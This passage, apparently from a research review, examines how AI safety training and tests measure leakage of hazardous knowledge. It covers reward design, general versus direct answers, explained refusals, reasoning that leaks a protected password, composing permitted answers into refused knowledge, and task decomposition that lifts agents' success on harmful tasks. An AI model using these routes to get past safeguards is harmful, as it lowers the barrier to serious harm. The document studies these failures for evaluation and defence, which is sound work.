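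In the second stage, the model writes answers and learns from their scores. One grading model scores each answer's safety from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A serious violation scores 0 for safety, so it earns no reward however helpful it is. Borderline violations get partial safety scores. An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal clearly and offers useful alternatives. The training therefore rewards explained refusals more than bare ones.

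Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores can also reward a small leak. Suppose someone asks how to open a combination lock without the code. One answer explains how to prove ownership to the manufacturer. It scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.6. Another answer adds a hint about which codes people usually choose. It scores 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.72. Training would favour the second answer unless its safety score fell below about 0.67. These scores are invented, and the first answer could score higher for helpfulness if it offered a better alternative, but the example shows that which answer training favours can depend on how heavily the safety grader penalises borderline answers.

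OpenAI's policy sets the limit at "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to harm. A response can do this by giving a procedure, fixing a problem in an existing plan, disclosing sensitive data or supplying ideas. This definition is close to uplift, because it concerns what the answer enables someone to do. But in the tests of the training, graders read the answers, and nobody measured what an asker could do afterwards.

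### OpenAI's results

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. In the other, they compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, two models that also differ in design, training data and general ability. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt.

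GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on other prompts. The controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, because GPT-5's improvement over o3 could partly reflect a more capable model.

In the controlled comparison, graders rated only safe answers for helpfulness, using the same scale of 1 to 4 for both models. Safe-completion training raised the average score on malicious prompts by more than a point. Much of that gain could come from harmless advice, since a flat refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2. But a score of 3 covers both a partial answer to the request, which may leak hazardous knowledge, and a concrete alternative to it, which may not, so the helpfulness score can't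 show how much of the gain was leakage.

Another test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some that sounded dangerous but were harmless. In the controlled comparison, the two models were about equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3. A grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its moderately or highly harmful answers were at most about 35% as common as o3's.

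Those percentages leave out every answer that the safety grader passed. A passed answer counts in the safety score as leaking nothing, even if it gave a useful hint. An appendix charts severity for all answers to the main set of prompts, but severity is a grader's estimate of possible harm and doesn't measure how much closer an asker came to the withheld answer.

Three to five people also rated each of the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. In the controlled comparison, 90% of the safe-completion model's answers were judged safe, against 87% of the other model's. These results make it less likely that the automated graders just favoured answers that followed the policy. But the reviewers were general knowledge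 workers, who might have missed a decisive detail that an expert would have spotted, and "borderline safe" answers were counted as safe.

### General answers to matched requests

*OpenSafeIntent* reports less favourable results for general answers. Each of its 115 sets of requests contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. For example, the three versions might ask how to open one's own lock after forgetting the code, how someone could open a lock without the code, and how to open a neighbour's lock.

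The researchers tested 20 models and sorted their answers to the dual-use requests by type. For the request about the lock, a high-level answer might explain in general terms why cheap locks fail. A reframed answer might explain how to do something safer, such as having the manufacturer reset the lock. A direct answer would explain how to open the lock. The table gives averages across the models. Outright refusals were too rare to include.

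| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the risky topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer, reframed task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |

The researchers conclude that leaving out the procedure doesn't reliably make an answer safe, because a general answer can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. The results support this, at least by the grader's standard, but they don't show that making an answer more general increases harm, or even fails to reduce it.

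The models chose which type of answer to give, and they may have given direct answers mainly to milder requests. Suppose that on riskier requests, 90% of direct answers and 60% of high-level answers are unsafe, while on milder requests the figures are 40% and 10%. High-level answers would then have an unsafe rate 30 percentage points lower on both kinds of request. But if 96% of high-level answers and 24% of direct answers go to riskier requests, the overall unsafe rates are 58% for high-level answers and 52% for direct answers, as in the table. A fair comparison would need all three types of answer to the same requests.

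Some of the difference between 19% and 58% could also come from how reframed answers are defined. A reframed answer is one that moves to a safer task, so if an attempt at reframing still gives away something dangerous, whoever sorts the answers may put it in another category. That would lower the rate for reframed answers.

The rates also don't measure the size of each leak, because the researchers reduced the grader's 0-to-3 harm scores to safe or unsafe. OpenAI's policy allows many high-level answers, so the two studies could classify the same answer differently.

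Models most often stayed safe across all three versions of a request when it asked for a plan or procedure, and less often when it asked for an explanation or for help with a problem. They may be better at recognising danger in step-by-step instructions than recognising the same danger in an explanation of why something works.

### Wording, recognition and grader error

Small changes in wording often changed whether the models answered safely. Across the five wordings of each dual-use request, the models' answers were all safe in 53% of cases, all unsafe in 21%, and mixed in 25%. A test with only one wording would therefore miss some unsafe answers that an asker could get by rephrasing.

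Chance probably explains some of the mixed results. Many of the models ran with settings that let their answers vary, and graders can be inconsistent too. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being graded unsafe, about 23% of sets of five answers would contain at least one unsafe grade, even if the prompts were identical. Repeating the same prompt five times would help separate this variation from the effect of paraphrasing.

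The researchers also tested whether models recognised the risk in requests they had answered unsafely. They showed each model the request again, without its earlier answer, and asked whether it called for a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. GPT-5.4 was among the models that more often recognised the need for limits. This suggests that some leaks happen while the model is writing, after it has judged the request correctly. But asking a model to choose a strategy may itself make it more cautious.

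The unsafe rates for dual-use requests could be too low. Four computer science students rated Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 120 prompts, and the researchers compared the grader's harm scores with the students' average. On dual-use requests, the grader was off by 0.78 points on average, while a single student differed from the other three by 0.56. The grader's bias was −0.71, so nearly all its error came from rating these answers as less harmful than the students did.

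The overall error (0.38 for the grader and 0.36 for a student) hides this problem because the grader did better than a student on benign and malicious requests. But the students weren't experts in most of the subjects and may have overrated some of the dangers. The check also covers only one model's answers. It gives little reason to trust the exact rates in the table and doesn't show whether the grader's bias was the same for each type of answer.

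### What an explained refusal can add

A refusal can reveal a lot if it names a missing step or corrects a false assumption, but it reveals nothing new if it only repeats the asker's own terms. Suppose a customer asks a baker for the recipe for a loaf and assumes that it contains yeast. If the baker says "I can't share that recipe", the customer learns nothing about how the loaf is made. "I can't tell you how long it rests in the fridge" reveals a step that the customer may not have known about, and "I can't share the recipe, but it doesn't contain yeast" corrects the customer's assumption.

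A baker who usually corrects customers' mistakes can confirm a customer's terms just by repeating them, as with database refusals. Giving a reason for refusing can also confirm a guess. If a customer asks whether the dough rests overnight and the baker replies, "I can't discuss that, because it's the secret of the recipe", the customer learns that it does.

In one sample refusal from Yuan and colleagues, the list of withheld details mostly repeats the request, while the suggested alternatives point a professional towards published standards and suppliers' documents. How much those pointers help depends on what the asker already knows.

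No published study appears to measure how much more explained refusals of hazardous requests help people, or weaker models standing in for them, than bare refusals do. The nearest evidence concerns guardrails that block unauthorised actions by AI agents. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time when the guardrail explained its rejections under hand-written rules and 30.3% when it gave no explanation. This suggests that explanations help attackers get past a guardrail, not that they teach a novice something dangerous.

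### Partial answers that count as refusals

Refusal rates don't help much with this question because they often combine bare and explained refusals. The grading instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) count a response as a refusal even if it includes explanations or alternative help. They count partial compliance with harmful details as compliance, so an obvious leak should be counted that way. A subtler leak, such as the baker's remark about yeast, would be counted only if the grader recognised it as a harmful detail. Lee and Lee's refusals that quoted a planted secret were much easier to spot.

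Stricter definitions of compliance can cause partial answers to be counted as refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied models that refuse harmless questions because they sound dangerous. Some answers looked cooperative but avoided the question or gave only part of what the user wanted. Kim and Kim wrote strict grading instructions that counted these answers as refusals.

The strict grader's agreement with human labels on 550 answers to harmless questions was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does. A looser grader, which counted vague or indirect help as compliance, scored 0.48. But the human labelers were also told to use the strict definition, so they were likely to agree more with the strict grader. Each answer had only one human label.

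The strict definition makes sense for harmless questions. A customer who asks how to blow up a balloon and gets only a warning hasn't received an answer. For a hazardous request, the same rule could label a response a refusal because it withheld the main answer, even though the rest helped the asker. Kim and Kim avoided this problem by using the looser grader for harmful requests. A study that used the strict grader for both kinds of request would report less partial leakage only because of its definition.

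*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also counts anything less than full compliance as a refusal, including general answers that seem cooperative and never say that anything is missing. A search for refusal phrases would count these same answers as successful attacks. *OpenSafeIntent* would probably class many of them as high-level answers, the type its grader most often judged unsafe.

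### Harmful content in visible reasoning

The experiments with private data showed that a model's reasoning can leak information that its final answer withholds. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model that sometimes wrote a protected password in its reasoning while checking a user's guess. A model might similarly recall dangerous details in its reasoning while deciding whether a request is dangerous.

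Safe-completion training doesn't directly discourage this, because its two grading models score only the final answer. Most safety tests also score only the final answer. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead labelled the reasoning sentence by sentence, covering 56,931 sentences from 1,018 pieces of reasoning by four open models. People labelled a small sample, and a language model then labelled the full set.

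About 69% of the sentences were harmful, but Kakkar and colleagues kept only reasoning that an earlier project had labelled harmful or partly harmful, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often reasoning leaks. They kept 46% of the 4,358 pieces of reasoning they started with. That share isn't a general rate either, because the earlier project had chosen many of its requests to provoke harmful answers.

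The labels are more useful for showing what harmful reasoning contains. Technical knowledge made up 39% of the sentences, and another 14% broke the task into steps or categories, which can reveal the structure of an answer. About 3% checked whether a claim was accurate, which could confirm a reader's guess. But most of this reasoning came from models that were complying with the request, so it may not resemble reasoning that ends in a refusal.

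Kakkar and colleagues also found seven requests where one model's output was labeled safer than another's. In two of the seven, the model with the safer label had a higher proportion of harmful sentences in its reasoning (62.5% versus 41.7% in one case). The two measures can therefore disagree, but seven comparisons are too few to show how often.

Larger samples also leave the rate unclear. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 41,000 prompts each and scored their reasoning and answers from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. It counts a leak when the reasoning scores at least 4 on some principle and the answer that follows doesn't. Every model's reasoning was more harmful on average than its answers, but the largest gap was only 0.028 points.

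An average gap that small could still include serious leaks. The gap would be about the same if one prompt in seven produced a harmless answer but reasoning with the worst possible score on one principle, and nothing else differed. Trivial differences on every prompt could also produce it.

*TRACE* (2026) reports that 46% of the reasoning and 45% of the final answers were unsafe in 5,000 samples from four models. These totals aren't enough to work out how many safe answers followed unsafe reasoning, because the unsafe reasoning and the unsafe answers could, in principle, come from entirely different samples.

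### The case for explaining

Users have good reasons to want explanations and partial answers. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to rate different responses to requests with an assigned benign or malicious motive. General information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But participants liked full compliance best whatever the motive, so a model that aimed only to please users would leak more hazardous knowledge.

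In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, a study of 599 participants, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that explanations made occasional refusals more satisfying but didn't help when refusals were frequent. These refusals were for lack of reliable information, and people may react differently when a model suggests that their request is dangerous.

Explanations also matter for fairness to people with legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition. Models refused 12.2% of the requests, and the most safety-focused model refused 19.5%. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Stating that the work was authorised didn't remove the difference.

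A defender who gets a bare refusal can't tell whether the task or a single word triggered it. An explanation could make that clear, but it could also give an attacker the same information about the filter. Citing only the general policy would be safer but less useful to the defender.

Specific reasons may also help models tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. Kim and Kim trained small models on different versions of the same refusals. One Llama model answered 80% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in one test when the reasons in its training examples named the requested action, and 66% when they were vaguer. It complied with 5% or less of plainly harmful requests in both cases. Naming the requested action only repeats what the asker said, so a reason can be specific without giving anything away. The scores for harmful requests record only whether the models complied, not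 whether their explanations revealed more than the asker had said.

Developers can also make a model explain less to some users than to others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A leakage test run from an ordinary account may therefore overstate what a flagged user would learn, but it is still the relevant test for a malicious user who hasn't been flagged.

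## Automated tests that combine many answers

A model's answers can each be acceptable and still add up to knowledge that the model would refuse to give. To measure this, researchers use a weaker language model in place of the asker. The weaker model first takes a test of proxy questions without help. It then reads a stronger model's replies to other, acceptable questions, combines their information and takes the test again. The uplift is the second score minus the first.

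Suppose a trainee baker scores 30 out of 100 on a quiz about a secret loaf, then scores 55 after reading a master baker's replies to general questions about dough and ovens. The replies gave an uplift of 25 points, even if none of them mentioned the loaf.

This design avoids some of the problems with grading one response at a time. A grader has to estimate how useful a hint would be, whereas this design measures whether the weaker model improves. Facts that the weaker model already knew add nothing, because they count towards the first score too. A convincing false answer, which can get high marks from a grader such as StrongREJECT, tends to lower the second score. But the result covers the whole set of replies, so it doesn't show a developer which reply to change. Hints can also be more useful together than separately, so an improvement may not come from any single reply.

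### The first experiment

Glukhov and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. They used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark that an automated safety filter had flagged as unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B supplied the replies, and two much smaller models stood in for the asker. The table shows the mean impermissible information leakage (IIL) for each small model, with standard errors. IIL measures the rise in the probability the small model assigns to the right answer, weighted by the final probability.

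| Model in place of the asker | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, so each score has two possible readings. For an asker who starts with no preference among four options, a score of 0.38 in base 2 means that belief in one option rose from 25% to 45%, and 0.95 means that it rose to 67%. With natural logarithms, the same scores mean that it rose to 52% and 81%.

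The paper's one clue to the logarithm base is inconclusive. Glukhov and colleagues skipped any question on which the small model's initial entropy was 0.5 or less. According to a footnote, this means the model gave no option a probability above about 0.97 on the remaining questions. The limit should be about 0.93 if they measured entropy in bits and 0.88 if they used natural logarithms, so 0.97 matches neither.

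The means also don't describe a typical question. If 19 questions in 100 raised the asker's belief from 25% to 100% and the rest left it unchanged, the mean would be 0.38 bits. A question that raised belief from 1% to 100% would score 6.6 bits and add 0.19 bits to the mean of 35 questions. A few such questions could account for much of Mistral's mean of 0.95 bits in biology, which would fit its large standard error.

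A more serious problem is that IIL can be positive when the asker has learned nothing. Suppose a small model starts with no preference, reads a lot of text and becomes certain of one option at random on every question. It will still be right only a quarter of the time. Each right answer scores 2 bits and each wrong one scores zero, so the mean is 0.5 bits. In base 2, both chemistry results are below that figure. With natural logarithms, the figure is 0.35 and all four results are above it, though an asker that starts by giving the right answer a probability below one quarter could score higher by luck. The experiment shows that the replies changed the small models' beliefs, but the mean IIL scores can't separate knowledge from overconfidence. Comparing the models' accuracy before and after they read the replies would do that better.

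### Questions built to measure uplift

In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (also published as *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and defined uplift as the difference between the weaker model's two scores. They replaced the WMDP questions because strong models seldom refuse them, so an asker doesn't need to combine answers. They found that combined replies gave lower scores on WMDP than asking the strong model directly.

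Their replacement, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, sets three requirements for each question. Weak models must fail it, or there is no room for uplift. Strong models with safety training must refuse it, or the asker could get the answer by asking directly. Strong helpful-only models must be able to answer it, or there is no knowledge to leak.

Few questions met all three. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidates based on WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers filtered them in three stages.

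| Stage | Questions kept |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,800 |
| Several strong helpful-only models all gave the same answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused | 1,227 |
| Weak models were wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The paper's appendix gives a different starting number, 7,500 candidates across three rounds. Of these, 57 survived, and the researchers then removed the seven most similar. By either count, at most about 1% of the candidates reached the final set.

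The last filter removed 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. Guessing alone would have removed far fewer, so the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, must have known something about most of them. A freely available model can often answer such questions, which supports the view that much of what models refuse to say adds little to what people can already get. The remaining 50 questions are exceptions, so the uplift on them shouldn't be taken as typical of refused questions.

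### Three baselines for the same result

GPT-5 scored 1.3% when the researchers asked it the 50 questions directly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3% in one version of the test and 50.6% in another after reading GPT-5's replies to acceptable questions. Most of the difference between the two models' scores isn't uplift.

GPT-5 scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because its refusals were counted as wrong answers. Its direct score therefore measures how often it refuses. A person whom GPT-5 refuses can still guess, so uplift has to be measured against what the weaker model can do without GPT-5. Brown and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B's own score as close to random guessing.

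They also ran a control in which Qwen2.5-7B both supplied and combined the replies, and it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of replies. This control accounts for any benefit from the extra reading and reasoning, which a comparison with guessing would wrongly credit to GPT-5.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Gain with GPT-5's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 asked directly | 1.3% | 44 to 49 points |
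| Guessing | 25% | 20 to 26 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B combining its own replies | 27.6% to 33.2% | 12 to 23 points |

With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. Running the test several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Part of the smallest gain in the table could therefore be due to chance.

The evidence is stronger for other models. With replies from OpenAI's o3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% to 82%, about 48 points above the highest control score. With replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 42% to 46%, and its scores with replies from the other four models fell in between. These results are strong evidence that acceptable replies can be combined to produce a refused answer, at least on this test. The effect varies a lot with the model that supplies the replies.

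The uplift was smaller on a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models refusing fewer of those questions. Fewer refusals would shrink the gap between the combined and direct scores, but they can't explain a smaller gain over the weaker model's own score.

### Effects of choosing the questions

Qwen2.5-7B helped to select the questions and was then tested on them. Questions it answered correctly were removed, so its starting score was low because of the selection. It will strongly favour a wrong answer on some of the remaining questions, and information that only weakens that preference will raise its score.

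Selecting hard questions is a reasonable way to find out whether uplift is possible. But the result would be a misleading estimate of how much a typical asker gains on a typical dangerous question, because the selection creates both the low baseline and the large room for improvement.

The answer key is a second weakness. The researchers kept a question only if several strong models agreed on its answer, and then treated that answer as correct. If those models share a mistake, the stronger model supplying the replies may well share it too, and the weaker model will then earn a point for learning something false.

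One check suggests that the answer key is mostly sound. Ten models that seldom refuse ranked in nearly the same order on the new questions as they did on general ability in biology, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. But stronger models may be more likely to agree with one another when they are wrong, which would raise the correlation without making the key more accurate. Experts would have to check the answers to rule this out.

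### When the weaker model isn't weak

Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. Anyone can download these models, so their scores show what someone could do without help from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5.

| Model in place of the asker | Alone | With GPT-5's replies | With Gemini 2.5's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
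| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

The largest gains, for Llama and Kimi, are misleading. Both models scored low on their own partly because they refused some of the questions, so some of the apparent uplift comes from getting around those refusals. This makes them poor substitutes for a human asker, who wouldn't refuse to answer their own question.

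The two larger Qwen models give a fairer comparison. GPT-5's replies added nothing measurable for Qwen3-235B and 10 points for Qwen2.5-72B, while Gemini's added 12 points for Qwen3-235B and 20 for Qwen2.5-72B. The standard errors on these gains are 4 to 6 points. Qwen3-235B alone did much better than the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5's help, so someone who could run the larger model would have had little reason to collect hints from GPT-5.

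The uplift from a given set of replies therefore shrinks as freely available models improve. Those models have probably improved a lot since this experiment. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on multiple-choice questions about chemical and biological hazards, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 scored close to GPT-5.4. If askers can use models like those without restrictions, a test with a 7-billion-parameter model as the baseline will overstate what a leading model adds.

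Low uplift against a strong baseline can mean that the asker already has access to the knowledge from another model, so it doesn't show that the knowledge is safe.

### Written answers instead of four options

All the results so far come from multiple-choice tests. Jin and colleagues treat a multiple-choice score as an upper bound on what a model could recall without seeing the options.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, measured how much a stronger model's permitted output improved a weaker model's written answers to eight open-ended tasks. They reported the gain as a share of the gap between the two models:

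share of gap recovered = (weaker model's score with help − its score alone) ÷ (stronger model's unrestricted score − weaker model's score alone)

If the weaker model scores 20 alone and 40 with help, and the stronger one scores 70, the help has recovered 40% of the gap. By the same formula, if an unrestricted GPT-5 could answer all 50 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 25% to between 45% and 51% would recover 27% to 34% of the gap. Because the measure is relative, it can look large when the two models are nearly equal, and it doesn't show whether the improved answer is good enough to use.

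For Llama 3.3 70B, the average share recovered was 39% when one automated grader compared parts of each answer with reference answers, and 62% when another counted expected technical keywords.

Human experts judged which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more effective. The comparison grader agreed with them 88% of the time and the keyword grader 75%, barely more than the 72% achieved by always choosing the longer answer. Kaunismaa and colleagues also had a model add realistic mistakes to good answers. The comparison grader lowered the score for 51% of the mistakes and the keyword grader for 11%. The comparison grader's figure of 39% is therefore the better estimate, though that grader still missed about half of the planted errors.

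For comparison, the study also tested material from the weaker model itself and a similar amount of text from open textbooks. Both produced little or no improvement. The textbook comparison is especially useful because it tests whether public information would have worked as well. But the textbooks went only up to undergraduate level, so specialist literature might have helped more.

Open-ended tests bring back the problem of unreliable graders, although uplift is less sensitive to some of their errors. The automated judge that Jin and colleagues used rated the harmfulness of answers 18.4 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than three experts did. If the error were the same for every answer, it would cancel out when researchers subtracted one score from the other to calculate uplift. But if the error grew with the length or fluency of an answer, it could still distort uplift, because a stronger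 model's help may well make answers longer and more fluent.

### Tests on newer models

The closest test on models from 2026 measures completed actions instead of knowledge. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven AI agents 253 harmful computer tasks in a closed test environment, first whole and then as separate parts. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six of the seven refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When they received the parts separately, they refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of the tasks, and their rate of full success rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%.

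A small model without refusal training completed none of the whole tasks, which suggests that the tasks required ability as well as willingness. The scoring was also more concrete than in a multiple-choice test, because about three quarters of the checks were fixed rules that tested for a specific change in the test environment, such as a new row in a database.

These results show that newer models still often help with the parts of a task they would refuse as a whole. The study doesn't replicate the uplift test, because no weaker model combined the stronger one's answers. The small model never attempted the separate parts, so the study doesn't show how many it could have done without help. A more capable model also prepared the parts, work that a weak asker would have to do alone.

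When the agents failed a task they had received in parts, they had usually made an error in carrying it out. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of those failures. Success rates on such a test could therefore rise as agents become more competent, even if they refuse just as often.

### From a weaker model to a person

Brown and colleagues suggest that unrestricted models can serve as cheap but imperfect substitutes for people without expertise. Using models makes the tests practical because a model can take the same test hundreds of times, and researchers can change one thing at a time without exposing anyone to dangerous information. People remember the questions, so their first attempt affects their second.

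But a weak model has some advantages over a novice that could help it gain more from a set of hints. Even a small language model has been trained on text from many fields, can handle their vocabulary and will process every reply in full. A novice may not understand the replies, or may give up.

In other respects, a model could gain less than a person. A person can look things up, ask a friend, notice that two replies conflict and return to the problem a week later. A 7-billion-parameter model may fail to combine facts that a careful reader would connect easily. A model's uplift is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on a person's.

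The tests also leave out everything that happens after someone has the answer, such as deciding whether to trust it, obtaining materials and recovering from mistakes. The trainee baker who went from 30 to 55 on the quiz has learned something about bread, but the quiz doesn't measure whether the next loaf rises. Measuring that requires trials in which people do the practical work.

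## Human trials of uplift

Researchers run trials to find out whether a model helps people do a task. Suppose they recruit 100 beginner bakers, give them all internet access, and give half of them an AI baking assistant as well. They choose that half at random so that the keenest bakers don't all end up in one group. The internet-only group is the baseline. Judges score the loaves without knowing who had help, because a judge who expects the assistant to work might mark its users' loaves higher. Before the trial starts, the researchers also write down which score they will use and how big a gain has to be to count, so that they can't measure height, crust, crumb and flavour and then report whichever one improved.

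Early trials found little uplift. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between plans that teams made with and without a language model. But the trial had only 15 teams, and Gupta and colleagues note that the models dated from summer 2023. OpenAI compared 100 people with and without GPT-4 and found at most a mild gain that wasn't statistically significant, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported no significant uplift in Meta's trial, in which teams of two worked for six hours. Models have improved so much since then that these results are now mostly of historical interest.

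### Questions answered at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems that need only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

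The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer with and without models. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. From a 5% baseline, the interval corresponds to accuracies of about 12% to 27%. Even the low end is a substantial gain, though most answers were still wrong.

Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, which make up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without models over two months. This lets researchers compare each person's results with and without models, but anything someone learned from a model could help on a later task without one and shrink the measured gain. The other 47 people, who could program, did the two remaining sets. Most did a single task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without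 models.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so lack of time could explain some of their disadvantage.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with models scored 42.2%. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was an exception: novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the novices' higher score to the back-and-forth between person and model. But some participants found that test's questions online, so a few may also have seen the answers.

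On one set of tasks, models gave novices no measurable advantage: they scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where models would have helped most. If so, telling someone which paper to read could be a valuable hint even when the answer contains no hazardous detail. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks and some models refused to help.

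### How much difficulty safeguards caused

According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards. The results section describes the same people as giving "no indication of difficulty", which is a weaker finding because it would include anyone who never met a refusal, or who met one and didn't mention it. The researchers looked for signs of difficulty mainly by having language models read what participants wrote.

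The percentages don't fit the number of participants either. For example, the paper states that 83.1% of novices with models tried to verify the models' answers, but no count out of 57 or fewer people rounds to 83.1%. This figure and the 89.6% would both fit counts out of 77, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how sure they were of their answers. When people with models said they were 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 45%, compared with about 35% for people without models. This overconfidence is a reason not to calculate impermissible information leakage (IIL) from people's stated confidence.

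### Work done in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with practical work. The study gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The five tasks used harmless materials but together resembled the work of producing a virus. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and could try each one as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

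The preregistered main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a rate ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

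Other outcomes favoured the models more. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which look only for improvement. Two-sided tests, which also look for harm to performance, would roughly double them. Leaving out people with poor attendance also weakens the benefit of random assignment, because models might affect who keeps coming.

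Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people reached each step with models than without, except at one final step. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones, because a participant who gets far in a task raises the count at every step along the way. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran an analysis that used only the furthest step each person reached in each task. They estimated the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. They also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

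Counting the steps participants complete can reveal partial help that a pass-or-fail result misses. But like a grader's partial score, the count doesn't show how hard the remaining steps are.

In the DNA assembly task, participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that models often gave incorrect advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

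### Why the two results differ

Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain the difference in their results. Safeguards can't explain it either, because the gain was larger in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the models had safeguards, than in Hong and colleagues' study, where the safety classifiers were switched off.

The kind of task is the most likely explanation. When a model can answer a question correctly, a novice only has to pass the answer on, but in a laboratory the novice still has to choose the right materials, handle them properly and notice when something has gone wrong.

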